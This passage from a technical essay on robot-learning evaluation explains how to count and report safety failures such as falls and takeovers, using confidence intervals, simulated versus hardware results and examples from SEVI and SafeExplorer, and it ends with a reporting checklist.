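Failures often come in clusters. A fall can loosen a joint and cause more falls, or one bad update can produce a series of them. A confidence interval that assumes failures are independent is then too narrow.

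Repeated runs help because they show how much the count actually varies. For SEVI's average of 15 unsafe events per session on hardware, Shithil and Liu report a standard deviation of 4. With only three runs, the usual 95 per cent interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average:

$$15 \pm 4.3 \times \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 5 \text{ to } 25 .$$

The ordinary critic averaged 35 events with a standard deviation of 3, which gives an interval of about 28 to 42. SEVI's true average could be anywhere from 5 to 25, but the two intervals do not overlap, so SEVI's advantage over the ordinary critic is unlikely to be luck.

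*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) advises always stating the number of trials behind a final success rate, because the same percentages are stronger evidence when they come from more trials. In its example, one policy succeeds at a pancake task in 15 of 18 trials (83 per cent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 per cent). Despite this gap, there is still an 11 per cent chance that the second policy is better.

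Detecting a small difference between two policies takes many trials. *Physical AI* calculates that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. By the same formula, failure rates of 1 and 2 per cent require about 2,300 trials of each. Robot trials are often not independent, because they share an operator, a set-up and a floor, and then even more are needed.

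### Three runs and a rare disaster

If none of three training sessions destroys the robot, the formula for a clean record shows that the true chance of losing it in a session could still be as high as 63 per cent. A laboratory would need 299 sessions without a loss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 1 per cent. At three hours each, as in the SEVI experiments, those sessions would take about 900 hours on the robot.

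Three runs can also miss an occasional very bad one. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of thousands of falls, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three will have that many.

The *SafeExplorer* results include several methods like this. Two batches of ten HalfCheetah runs, with the same settings and Recovery RL's way of recording takeovers, averaged 1,298 and 2,852 falls. In both batches, the standard deviation was larger than the average because a few runs had most of the falls. Reporting the count from every run, rather than only the average, would show this.

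Testing components separately can reduce the problem. A team can drop a robot onto a mat 100 times to learn how often a fall breaks it, then multiply that probability by the number of falls expected during training to estimate how many will break the robot. The estimate depends on the test falls being as hard as those during training.

### What a full count includes

Papers usually count only the failures that happen while the task policy is learning. A laboratory that repeats the work will also have the failures that happen outside this phase.

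Preparing a safety system can itself require failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 failed attempts to set SEVI's thresholds, more than the roughly 45 unsafe events in its three sessions combined. Including those attempts raises SEVI's total to about 95, compared with 168 for the method without takeovers, so the reduction in failures is 43 per cent rather than 73. This total still omits the failures used to train the critic. Staged failures can be gentler than accidental ones, so they should be reported on a separate line.

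The comparison also depends on where the count of failures stops. SafeExplorer's Ant used a recovery policy saved partway through its training, after 17,723 falls. Training continued to 21,425 falls, but the team did not use the later versions. Counting all of these falls reduces the overall improvement over PPO from a factor of 2.0 to 1.7. If 40 training runs share the recovery policy and the count stops at the saved version, the factor rises to 29.

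**Blocked actions.** The number of times a recovery policy takes over shows how much depends on the safeguard, although a blocked action is not itself a failure. In one HalfCheetah run, the recovery policy intervened 80,546 times, while the average run had 15 falls. If one more in every thousand of those interventions had ended in a fall, the run would have had about 80 more falls. On Ant, the recovery policy controlled the robot for 28 per cent of training steps.

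**Discarded runs.** Suppose a laboratory finishes four runs with 8, 10, 10 and 12 falls, and abandons a fifth after 45 falls because the robot broke. The average is 10 without the fifth run and 17 with it. Even 17 is probably too low, because the fifth run ended early. *SafeExplorer* states that no runs were excluded after the results were seen.

**Tuning on the robot.** Choosing settings usually means training with several and keeping the best. For the method with a takeover penalty, *SafeExplorer* tried three penalties on the simulated Go1, in 29 runs altogether. The best penalty averaged 2,314 falls per run, and one run with each of the three would total about 10,500 falls. Someone who copies the best penalty avoids most of those falls, but only if it also suits their robot.

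Counting failures and comparing methods both depend on logging each failure during training. *SafeExplorer* did not record individual falls in some of its CPO runs and had to estimate their number from episode lengths. For Ant, this gave only a range, from 11,119 to 19,078 falls.

### What simulated falls can say about hardware

Simulators are good for comparing methods under identical conditions, as in several of the *SafeExplorer* comparisons. Simulated runs are also easy to repeat, which lets researchers see rare bad runs.

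The HalfCheetah result of 255 times fewer falls than PPO has a 95 per cent interval of 148 to 491. That interval covers only variation between simulated runs, not the sim-to-real gap.

The failure count also depends on how the simulator defines a fall. The standard HalfCheetah never ends an episode early, so a count of early endings is always zero. *SafeExplorer* added a rule that counts a fall when the body pitches more than about 90 degrees or its height leaves a set range. For Go1, a fall means the body drops below 22 centimetres, rises above 65 or tips more than 60 degrees. A real quadruped might dip to 21 centimetres and keep walking, or crush a foot against a step while staying within all these limits.

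Simulated training is also much longer than training on hardware. *SafeExplorer* mentions earlier work in which a real robot trained for about 20 minutes. In that time, the Go1 would take 120,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the 16 million it takes in simulation. The method with the fewest falls over the whole run might not have the fewest in the first 20 minutes, so a team planning a short hardware run should compare falls early in training.

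A simulated count also leaves out wear and the number of falls that a real robot would survive.

A few hardware trials can partly correct a simulated estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a small number of real tests with many simulated ones and get a valid interval for real performance. One way is to run the same starting positions in both. Suppose a policy falls in 8 per cent of 10,000 simulated episodes, and the team repeats 40 of them on the robot. The simulated robot fell in three of those 40, and the real robot falls in the same three and in three others. The real rate is therefore 7.5 percentage points higher than the simulated rate in the same episodes. Adding this difference to the original 8 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 15.5 per cent, plus or minus about 8 points. The hardware trials alone would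 give 15 per cent, plus or minus about 11 points.

This works for a fixed policy. To correct a count of failures during learning, a team would have to repeat whole training runs on hardware, and each run would give only one comparison.

### A reporting checklist

- Say whether the failures happened on hardware or in a simulator, what counted as one, and how the team detected them.
- Give the number of each kind of failure for every run, with the hours and episodes of learning. Include runs that the team abandoned.
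- If failures can last, add the cost rate and the longest unsafe run.
- Report final performance beside the count, with the number of test trials and with any safeguard switched on and off.
- For failures before success, fix the level in advance and state how many runs reached it.
- Put an interval on every count. For a count of zero, give the upper limit.
- List separately the failures from preparing the safety system and from tuning, and the number of takeovers and human interventions.
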